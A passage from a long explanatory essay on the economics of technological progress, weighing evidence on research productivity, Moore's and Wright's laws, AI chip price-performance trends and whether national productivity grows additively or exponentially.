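| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | not comparable |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | not comparable |
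| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

For crops, output is the growth of yields per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effect of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research on better seeds grew much faster, so research productivity fell for all four crops. It still fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but not for cotton, when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included.

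In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of clinical trials and other publications about them. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, and with less than one by 2006. This suggests that progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder, which an equation with a constant beta does not allow.

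The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but measures ideas less directly. It uses growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of successful research. Among 469 listed firms with sales data for three decades, research productivity fell by a factor of 9 on average. It rose at about 12% of them and stayed roughly constant at only 4%. A company's sales growth can slow because its market is full, even if its researchers are as inventive as ever, so I put less weight on these numbers than on those for chips.

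The results for the whole economy count against the argument that returns stay constant because new products make up for falling research productivity within each existing one. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has declined slightly. Bloom and colleagues admit that the argument could still be right if all of the extra research had gone into improving existing products, with no increase in the effort to invent new ones. They consider this unlikely because no growth model explains why a growing population would allocate its research that way.

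Beta is far lower for chips than for the economy as a whole, but research productivity has fallen faster for chips because they improved so quickly. The transistor count doubled five times in a decade, with a small increase in difficulty each time. Total factor productivity, growing at about 1.5% a year, takes 46 years to double, and a beta of 3.4 implies that maintaining that growth after one doubling takes more than ten times the research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify spending ever more on research.

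The two betas are not strictly comparable because they use different measures of technology. If a chip's usefulness grew only as the cube root of its transistor count, beta for usefulness would be 0.6 and the returns ratio would be about 1.7. The high returns on chip research are measured in transistors, which do not directly measure economic value.

### Whether to count ideas as percentages

These results for chips all assume that an idea improves the technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that this assumption determines the results. Some ideas do produce percentage improvements. For example, a design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor makes room for 11% more transistors, however many there were before. But a thinner material on one side of each transistor might save a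 fixed amount of space, and such an idea needn't scale in the same way.

If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the result reverses. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing by the 18-fold rise in effort gives a 64,000-fold increase in research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also accepted that progress had become harder on the measure Bloom and colleagues used, but asked why that measure should be the benchmark.

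Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the unit of progress between cases. Life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, so the medical estimates count years of life saved rather than percentage gains. Crop yields have also risen along a roughly straight line, yet the crop estimates use percentages. If economists always choose the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however much those researchers achieve.

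In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose to measure progress in percentages because rising living standards depend on exponential growth. They argue that if a technology improves only linearly while research on it grows exponentially, that strengthens the case that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

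The criticism of the paper's title and medical comparisons is fair, but it does not vindicate the constant-returns assumption. That assumption is about percentage growth, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit of an idea does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. The assumption could also have passed the chip test, since research effort might have stayed flat while the transistor count grew.

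The two descriptions of chip research are compatible, as they always are when beta is between 0 and 1. Romer's equation would require each researcher in 2014 to add 1.16 million times as many transistors a year as a researcher did in 1971. According to Guzey and colleagues' figures, each added 64,000 times as many.

### Patents and productivity growth

Counting patents is another way to avoid the problem of units. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links US patents to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021, and uses them to examine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

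They found no general decline in the first step. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Within a given firm, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. These are correlations, but they control for lasting differences between firms.

Patent quality could have fallen as the number of patents rose, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Both were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged in the middle and then fell back. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The decline was in the growth that patents and the other measured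 characteristics of firms do not explain.

The results depend on which firms are studied. Among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level estimates, patents per research dollar ended slightly lower than they started. Listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, while manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%. A study of only one of these groups would therefore miss a growing part of American invention.

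This seriously challenges the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that exponential growth takes more and more research. In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending tripled after 1977 while sales per worker kept growing at roughly the same rate. A constant research budget might therefore not have been enough to sustain that growth, whichever step became less productive.

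Patents per dollar also don't directly test for constant returns. If every patent raised productivity by the same percentage, a fixed research staff could keep growth steady with a constant number of patents per researcher. But Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. On that measure, a fixed staff could keep growth steady only if patents per researcher rose in proportion to the stock, as designs per researcher do in Romer's model.

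The cause of the gap between research and growth still matters for forecasting. If technology gets harder to improve, the difficulty will return whenever research advances further. If the cause is regulation, weaker competition or a slower spread of ideas between firms, policy might fix it, and beta estimated from national data would be too high. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes an explanation of this second kind, that ideas may have become harder to sell. Such explanations are weaker for chips, because the chip estimate measures transistors rather than sales.

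### Whether the extra researchers are as good

The estimates could also be wrong about the amount of research input. Dividing spending by wages gives less weight to weaker researchers only if their pay is lower in proportion to their ability. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it is, and construct a scenario in which the 18-fold rise in chip research disappears.

The calculation starts from the 8-fold estimate of the rise in research, which excludes most research outside semiconductors. If half of the remaining semiconductor research in 2014 went into things like sensors and solar cells, the rise would be 4-fold. If the best engineers also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, there would be no rise. If ageing companies had also become twice as bad at turning research into products, chip research would have become twice as easy.

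Guzey and colleagues say it is extremely unlikely that the research needed to double the transistor count stayed constant. They offer the scenario to show how much depends on unmeasured factors. The first two steps seem to be reasonable kinds of adjustment, although the factor of two for other uses is a guess. A 4-fold rise in effort would lower beta to 0.09 and raise the returns ratio to about 11. The third step depends on a large loss of talent that wages don't reflect. A bureaucratic company really does need more researchers to achieve the same progress, so the last step doesn't correct the count of researchers. But it would mean that some of the decline comes from how companies are run rather than from the difficulty of the technology.

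*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses data on earnings in research and other work to estimate that the average ability of researchers across the economy has fallen substantially. People with the most aptitude for research tend to choose it first, so as research takes up a larger share of the workforce, it draws in people with less aptitude. Part of the measured decline in research productivity would then be due to this fall in average ability.

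This effect is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research levels off. Ekerdt and Wu find that accounting for it nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that semi-endogenous models predict. That rate equals the returns ratio multiplied by the growth of research effort, so their correction implies a much higher returns ratio for the economy than one calculated from raw spending figures. Ideas still get harder to find after the correction, but more slowly.

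## Evidence from the records of many technologies

Economists have measured the research effort behind only a few technologies, but they have cost records for dozens. With these records, they can test Moore's Law in a different way, by checking whether a technology's past costs alone could have been used to predict its later ones. Exponential trends predict costs fairly well over ten or twenty years, although the errors are large. But because time, production and research effort usually rise together, a successful forecast doesn't show which of them drives progress.

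### Hindcasting with rival formulas

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It compares five formulas that involve production with a general version of Moore's Law, in which the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit falls by the same percentage every year.

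They tested the formulas by hindcasting. They chose a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, forecast the cost in every later year and checked the forecasts against the record, then repeated this for other starting years. They measured errors as differences between logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half the true cost.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
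|---|---|---|
| Wright's Law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's Law with a one-year lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright's Law |
| Moore's Law | Calendar time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
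| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly, so dropped from the ranking |

The five ranked formulas performed similarly, and errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The test gave Wright's Law the production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Moore's Law needed only the date, which makes its near tie with Wright's Law more impressive.

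Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of 2 either way. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about 5.

### Moore's Law as a random walk

The solar forecast has an odd feature. Solar costs had risen above their long-run trend shortly before 2009, and the formula predicted that they would drop sharply back to it within a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoid this by treating Moore's Law as a random walk with drift:

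log of cost this year = log of cost last year + drift + random shock.

The drift is the technology's average yearly change. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive, the forecast starts from the higher price and then falls at the usual rate.

A forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if each has a standard deviation of K, their combined variance after h years is K² × h. The forecaster may also have misjudged the drift. An estimate from m years of data has a variance of K²/m, and the resulting error grows in proportion to the horizon, which adds K² × h²/m. Together these give

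expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m).

With five years of data, the misjudged drift and the new shocks contribute equally at a horizon of five years. At twenty years, the misjudged drift contributes four times as much.

Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on 53 technologies, using five annual cost changes for each forecast. They made more than 6,000 forecasts with horizons of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. To match these larger errors, they let part of each shock carry over into the next year. The carry-over that fit the errors was 0.63, while a direct estimate from the cost records gave only 0.25. The test is therefore stronger evidence for how the errors grow with the horizon than for how large they are overall.

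Their forecast for solar modules shows how wide the band can be. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The previous 33 years gave a drift of −10% a year and a K of 15%. By 2030, seventeen years of drift would lower the price to

$0.82 × e^(−1.7) ≈ $0.15.

The simple formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, and the carry-over raises it to about 1.07. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the price is the square root of this, 1.03, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8. The price in 2030 therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and a 95% chance of being between 2 cents and $1.18. It has about a 5% chance of being higher than in 2013.

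If progress generally slowed as technologies matured, trend forecasts would tend to be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond find a slight tendency of this kind at long horizons, but it isn't statistically significant for forecasts of up to eleven years, and few of their records are long enough to test forecasts much beyond that. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend forecasting, describes a later test on six energy technologies, whose costs instead fell faster than every method had predicted, including methods based on expert opinion.

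### Why Wright's Law and Moore's Law give the same curve

Sahal explained in 1979 why forecasts based on time and on production can be so similar. Suppose that cost falls at a continuous rate g and cumulative production, Z, grows at a continuous rate q. Setting both to 1 at the start,

cost = e^(−g × t) and Z = e^(q × t).

The second equation gives t = ln(Z)/q. Substituting this into the first gives

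cost = Z^(−g/q),

which is Wright's Law with an exponent of g/q. The derivation says nothing about learning from production. Any two exponential trends will produce a Wright curve, even if neither affects the other.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated the three quantities separately for 51 technologies. Sahal's ratio was close to the measured exponent for most of them, as in the first four rows below.

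| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (g) | Yearly growth of cumulative production (q) | g/q | Measured Wright exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 45% | 63% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 12% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 3.6% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 36% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is worse for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Such cases are rare because cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in annual production. If annual production grows by about 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, cumulative production growth has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts from Wright's Law were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's Law, and that the two sets of errors were usually in the same direction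 and of similar size.

Sahal's argument also applies to research. The returns ratio of about 5 for chips compares two smooth trends, so it describes the effect of research only if research caused the growth, which the trends alone can't establish.

Even if cost and production are really linked, lower costs may be raising production, rather than production lowering costs, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose manufacturers learn nothing from production, but costs fall 5% a year for other reasons. If demand grows 5% a year by itself and another 5% because of the lower price, production grows 10% a year. The Wright exponent is then 0.5, and each doubling of production appears to cut costs by 29%.

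*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space falls by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload capacity ever launched, and that this relation fits the data especially well since 2000. Even a very close fit is hard to interpret. Launch companies may have learned from experience, but cheaper launches also attract more payload.

### Production and time during the Second World War

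To separate the effects of production and time on costs, economists need a period when production didn't follow a smooth exponential and buyers cared little about price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, so output rose steeply and later levelled off or fell. For example, Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

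The study estimates how much of the fall in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much happened regardless. Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle fell by 6.6% a month on average, while cumulative production grew by 20.1% a month. Each 1% increase in cumulative production was associated with a 0.217% fall in hours, so production accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2, or a third of the total.

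| Records | Number of series | Monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in "roughly similar proportions". Adding a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department makes the estimated effect of production on contract prices disappear, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original result. Different assumptions about how much firms had produced before the war can raise the share explained by time to about 70%.

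The results are still good evidence that production lowers costs and that ordinary Wright curves can overstate the effect. Leaving out the time trend makes the effect of production look almost 80% larger in the second and third sets of records.

The study doesn't show that half of technological progress would happen without research. Military research grew very quickly during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for the research behind each product, so either half of the split could include the effects of research.

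### Breaks in the chip record

Both formulas assume that a technology's underlying rate of improvement is constant, but chips have had several abrupt changes. One was the end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s. After that, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), faster clocks were no longer clearly worth the extra power. Engineers had previously limited power use by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), they struggled to go below about 1 volt, and an insulating layer in each transistor leaked too much current once it was less than seven atoms thick.

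A forecast that extrapolated the trend in clock speeds would have been badly wrong. Doubling every two years from 4 GHz in 2006 gives about 4,000 GHz in 2026.

New insulating materials let transistors keep shrinking after clock speeds stalled. *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025) reports that transistor density doubled every two years until 2017, although two of the later generations took longer to develop. The Shape of Code says that shrinking slowed around 2014, and that names such as "7 nm" no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.

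The slowdown has been severe for SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that SRAM density rose by only about 13% between the 7 nm and 5 nm generations. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) finds that SRAM cells have barely shrunk since the 7 nm generation.

A modest slowdown can take years to show up in a forecasting test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study that fitted Moore's Law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and tested the resulting forecast on the next four years. All the later counts fell within the forecast's error band. But if the doubling time had lengthened from two years to two and a half in 2014, counts would have been only 24% below the old trend by 2018.

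Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, is a much harder case for trend forecasting. Its cost fell by about 45% a year in Farmer and Lafond's 37-year record, but the cost per byte has since been flat for more than a decade. With their estimates for DRAM and the same carry-over as for solar, the random-walk model gives less than a 1% chance that DRAM's cost would not fall over ten years. One such miss among 53 technologies is not very surprising, but it shows that a long, steep trend can end without much warning.

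*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021) describes chip progress as a series of S-curves instead of one exponential. Each curve rises quickly and then levels off. Together they can look like a steady exponential if a new method arrives whenever an old one stops producing gains. On this view, past growth is a poor guide to the future unless engineers have another method ready.

### Price and performance of AI chips

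For AI, the new method was to perform many simple calculations at once. Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do this well. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 chips that NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, rose by 62% a year. Release prices rose by 15% a year, and performance per dollar rose by 41%, the pace of Moore's Law.

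Other measures improved more slowly. Performance per dollar on 32-bit numbers rose by 31% a year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, rose by only 8% a year per dollar. At these rates, 16-bit performance per dollar doubles every two years and bandwidth per dollar every nine. An AI system that spends most of its time moving data will therefore benefit much less from new chips than the growth in 16-bit performance suggests.

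Some of the gains in speed came from changes that designers can't keep repeating. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and special circuits for matrix multiplication in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold, which accounts for more than three of the nearly thirteen doublings since 2007. Some of the doublings in Moore's 1975 analysis similarly came from "cleverness".

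Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead measures the chips that customers bought. Their performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

Three years of data that include one large jump are a weak basis for a long forecast. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend matters as much as future shocks once the forecast extends three years ahead. Epoch AI's measure also uses peak speeds and purchase prices, so a change in NVIDIA's profit margin would affect it even if the technology stayed the same.

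AI chips have continued to improve at about the historical pace of Moore's Law or faster, despite the breaks in the trends for clock speed, density and memory. The price-performance figures don't show how much research this took.

### Technologies missing from the record

The forecasting tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Nagy and colleagues used whatever records they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes products that failed quickly. In their study of 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues warn that the database draws on published experience curves instead of a representative sample. Researchers have less reason to publish such a curve for a product that never became cheaper.

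Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data didn't clearly show falling costs. These included crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that nuclear reactors have sometimes become more expensive as the industry gained experience. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster partway through a record couldn't have done. Their estimate of a 5% chance that solar modules would become more expensive therefore depends on solar being one of the technologies that keep improving.

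Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil shocks of that decade. This selection is a bigger problem for the claim that technologies in general improve exponentially than for the comparison between Moore's Law and Wright's Law, because both laws were tested on the same records.

### Why good forecasts don't reveal the cause

The hindcasts support extending a trend, with a wide error band, when investment, production and research are likely to keep growing as before. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data, so the records offer little evidence of what happens when a possible cause of progress weakens.

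Even if research effort had stopped growing, the forecasts might not have revealed it. Consider a technology that improves by 35% a year, with the difficulty parameter of 0.2 estimated for chips. If its research effort stops growing, it will be 14 times better after ten years instead of 33 times, a shortfall of a factor of 2.3. But if its costs are as volatile as those of transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data, a ten-year forecast based on 37 years of history has a standard deviation of about a factor of 3. After twenty years the shortfall is a factor of 14, which is still within two standard deviations, so a forecaster could mistake the effect of diminishing returns for chance for two decades.

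## Evidence from national productivity

National productivity records cover more than a century, long enough to distinguish a gradual slowdown from chance variation. They also raise the question of whether technology in the whole economy grows exponentially at all, which is more basic than how much research is needed for progress. In the United States, total factor productivity (TFP) has grown roughly linearly since the 1930s. Over the past ten thousand years, however, growth has accelerated too much for any constant growth rate to describe it.

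### A fixed percentage or a fixed amount

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compares two models of TFP. In the exponential model, each year's gain is a fixed percentage of the current level. In the additive model, the gain is a fixed amount:

exponential: TFP after t years = starting level × (1 + g)^t

additive: TFP after t years = starting level + b × t.

The table starts both models at a TFP of 1, with a gain of 0.025 in the first year.

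| Years | Exponential TFP | Additive TFP | Additive growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 3.44 | 2.25 | 1.1% |

The models differ by only 2% after ten years, but by 53% after fifty.

In the additive model, incomes can still rise by a larger amount each year, because better technology makes investment more worthwhile and so raises capital per worker. If capital earns a third of national income, output per hour is eventually proportional to TFP to the power 1.5, so doubling TFP raises it 2.8-fold. The percentage growth rate of output per hour still falls towards zero.

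If research effort were constant, additive growth in TFP would imply a difficulty parameter, beta, of 1. But US research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP has risen less than fivefold. For yearly TFP gains to stay the same despite the extra research, beta has to be about 3, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. So even if TFP grows in a straight line, each researcher adds less to it over time.

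### Philippon's forecasting tests

Philippon's main data are yearly TFP figures for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. In one test, he fitted the additive and exponential models to US data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast TFP up to 2019. Both models fit the earlier data about equally well, but the additive forecast stayed close to actual TFP while the exponential forecast was much too high. US TFP rose each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. If growth is additive, the slowdown in American productivity growth needs no special cause, because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

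He then made forecasts from each year in the record, using only earlier data and updating the trend as new figures arrived. For the United States, the exponential model's typical error was 24% larger than the additive model's ten years ahead and 44% larger twenty years ahead. The additive model was also more accurate in all 23 countries.

Many of these countries were catching up with the United States, and growth should slow as a country runs out of foreign technology to copy. The US result is therefore better evidence about technology itself. Yearly gains haven't been constant everywhere, either, since they fell by more than half in Japan and the euro area after 1990.

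A revised version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) tested whether chance could explain the US result by simulating 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model outperformed the exponential one by as much as it did in the postwar data in only 2% of these histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. This is good evidence against a constant growth rate, but some other curve with a falling growth rate might fit as well as a straight line.

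### Breaks in the line

A single straight line can't describe TFP over several centuries, because Philippon finds that the yearly gain jumped in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The revised paper estimates TFP from British income per person before 1930 and uses American TFP after that. The growth rates below are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Yearly gain (TFP in 1930 = 1) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
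|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the later two jumps to technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity and the combustion engine, which came into large-scale use decades after they were invented. The jump around 1650 is harder to explain, and may partly reflect people working longer hours.

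He suggests a hybrid model in which the yearly gain is normally constant but has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of jumping to a new value proportional to current TFP. Growth is then additive within an era and closer to exponential across eras. In the table, each era starts with a higher growth rate than the one before, so the long-run pattern is faster than exponential.

Philippon argues that growth can be exponential within an era only if discoveries feed back into the tools that produced them. A microscope that helps researchers find new drugs meets this condition only if the drugs also help to build better microscopes. He considers Moore's Law "probably better than linear but worse than exponential", given how much research it has required.

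### A Bayesian comparison

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, estimate how probable each model is. (The first author is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory.) Both of their models let the trend drift slightly each year. At each date from 1890 onwards, each model gives a probability distribution for US TFP ten years later, and it scores well if it gave the actual outcome a high probability.

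The analysis started with a 90% probability on the exponential model and gave the scores only a quarter of their usual weight, because the standard formula can produce near-certain probabilities from noisy data. With this lower weight, a difference in scores that would normally multiply the odds by 20 only roughly doubles them. The additive model's probability stayed near 10% until the 1970s and then rose to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The data for 1909 to 1949, which Solow used in 1957, are not enough to tell which model is better, so his choice of exponential growth was reasonable at the time.

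The near-certainty overstates the evidence. Ten-year forecasts made one year apart share nine years of outcomes, so a single surprise is counted many times, and the reduced weight may not fully correct for this. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't reject a model in which yearly gains grow more slowly than in the exponential one.

They also tested which model better explains forecasts of American productivity from a survey of professional forecasters and from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Both sets matched the additive model, except for some optimistic White House forecasts from 2017 to 2021. This is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because at a starting rate of 1% the two models differ by less than half a percent after ten years. The forecasts show that professionals expected slow growth, but they are little evidence that professionals expected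 linear growth.

The additive model had smaller errors for 22 of the 23 countries in the international data. The paper's text gives Ireland as the exception, but its table gives Greece. China's record since its break around 1980 does not clearly favour either model. A July 2026 version by Jones and colleagues limits the main claim to the United States and describes growth there as "conditionally additive".

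### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Evidence from the very long run points the other way. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) uses population as an indicator of technology, because for most of history better farming increased population rather than income. In his basic model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and inventions eventually spread to everyone. More people mean faster technological progress, which supports more people, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size.

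| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across Kremer's 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those with larger starting populations advanced faster.

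Additive progress can produce this acceleration too. If each person adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, the total gain still rises as the population grows. In this case, a population eight times larger grows four times as fast in Kremer's model. More generally, growth accelerates in his model if the duplication parameter, lambda, exceeds beta times land's share of output. If lambda is 1 and land's share is a third, this holds for any beta below 3. Growth can therefore speed up while ideas get harder to find, as long as better technology keeps increasing the number of people looking for them.

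This feedback weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the old pattern and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in the decade after their forecast.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a similar model to world output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks that could delay or prevent an explosion. In the fitted model, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and the median date for infinite output is 2047.

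Roodman acknowledges that infinite output is physically impossible and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Recent growth already fits the projection poorly. Leaving the shocks aside, an explosion in 2047 implies that world output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it had grown by about 3.6% a year since 2000.

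### Weaknesses in the evidence

TFP is a poor measure of technology because it includes everything that raises output apart from the labour and capital that economists count. Boppart and Li (2021), in *Productivity slowdown*, relate TFP to both innovation and differences in firms' markups over cost. TFP growth can therefore slow even if invention doesn't, and Fort and colleagues' patent data suggest that something like this may have happened.

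Whether TFP follows a straight line also depends on how one defines it. Philippon's preferred US measure includes the effects of better education. Without those effects, yearly gains appear to shrink, although the trend isn't statistically significant. Some economists measure technology by how much it multiplies the value of an hour's work, which amounts to raising TFP to the power 1.5. If TFP follows a straight line, this measure curves upwards. Exponential growth would look exponential on both measures, so the finding that growth rates have fallen is more robust than the finding that growth is linear.

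The blog post *Report likelihood ratios* objects that the additive model fits the data better partly because productivity growth has become less volatile. The additive model assumes shocks of constant absolute size, which shrink in percentage terms as TFP rises. The post calculates that US data since 1954 are about 50 times as likely under the additive model as under a simple exponential one. If both models allow volatility to change, the ratio drops to 1.56, which would raise the probability of the additive model from 50% to only 61%.

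Jones and colleagues also allowed volatility to change, and the additive model still performed better. Their test uses ten-year forecasts, while the post compares year-to-year changes, which are weak evidence of the shape of a long curve. The additive model's advantage therefore seems real, but smaller than either the 50-fold ratio or the near-100% probability suggests.

Philippon identified the breaks in hindsight, and with enough breaks, straight lines can approximate almost any curve. He says a statistician using the additive model wouldn't have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850. *Report likelihood ratios* finds that an exponential model with the same number of breaks fits the British record far better than the additive one, although its author doubts the exact figures. For the United States after 1890, Jones and colleagues allowed the exponential model as many breaks as the additive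 one, or one more, and the additive model still performed better. The objection about breaks is therefore strongest for the centuries before 1890.

Ancient figures are much less reliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that a standard series for world output combines Kremer's population figures with modern income data, and that another relies heavily on the same 1978 reference work as Kremer for years before 1500, so agreement between these series is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate. Kremer argues that random errors would hide his pattern rather than create it, since underestimating a population makes its later growth look too fast.

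Roodman's close fit may also partly reflect the smoothness of the reconstructed data. Most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth should fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness.

These problems cast doubt on Roodman's date, but the evidence for the acceleration doesn't depend on precise data. At 1% growth a year, two people would have more than 5 billion descendants in about 2,200 years, so population growth must have been far slower for most of human history than in the twentieth century.

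### When a constant growth rate is a reasonable default

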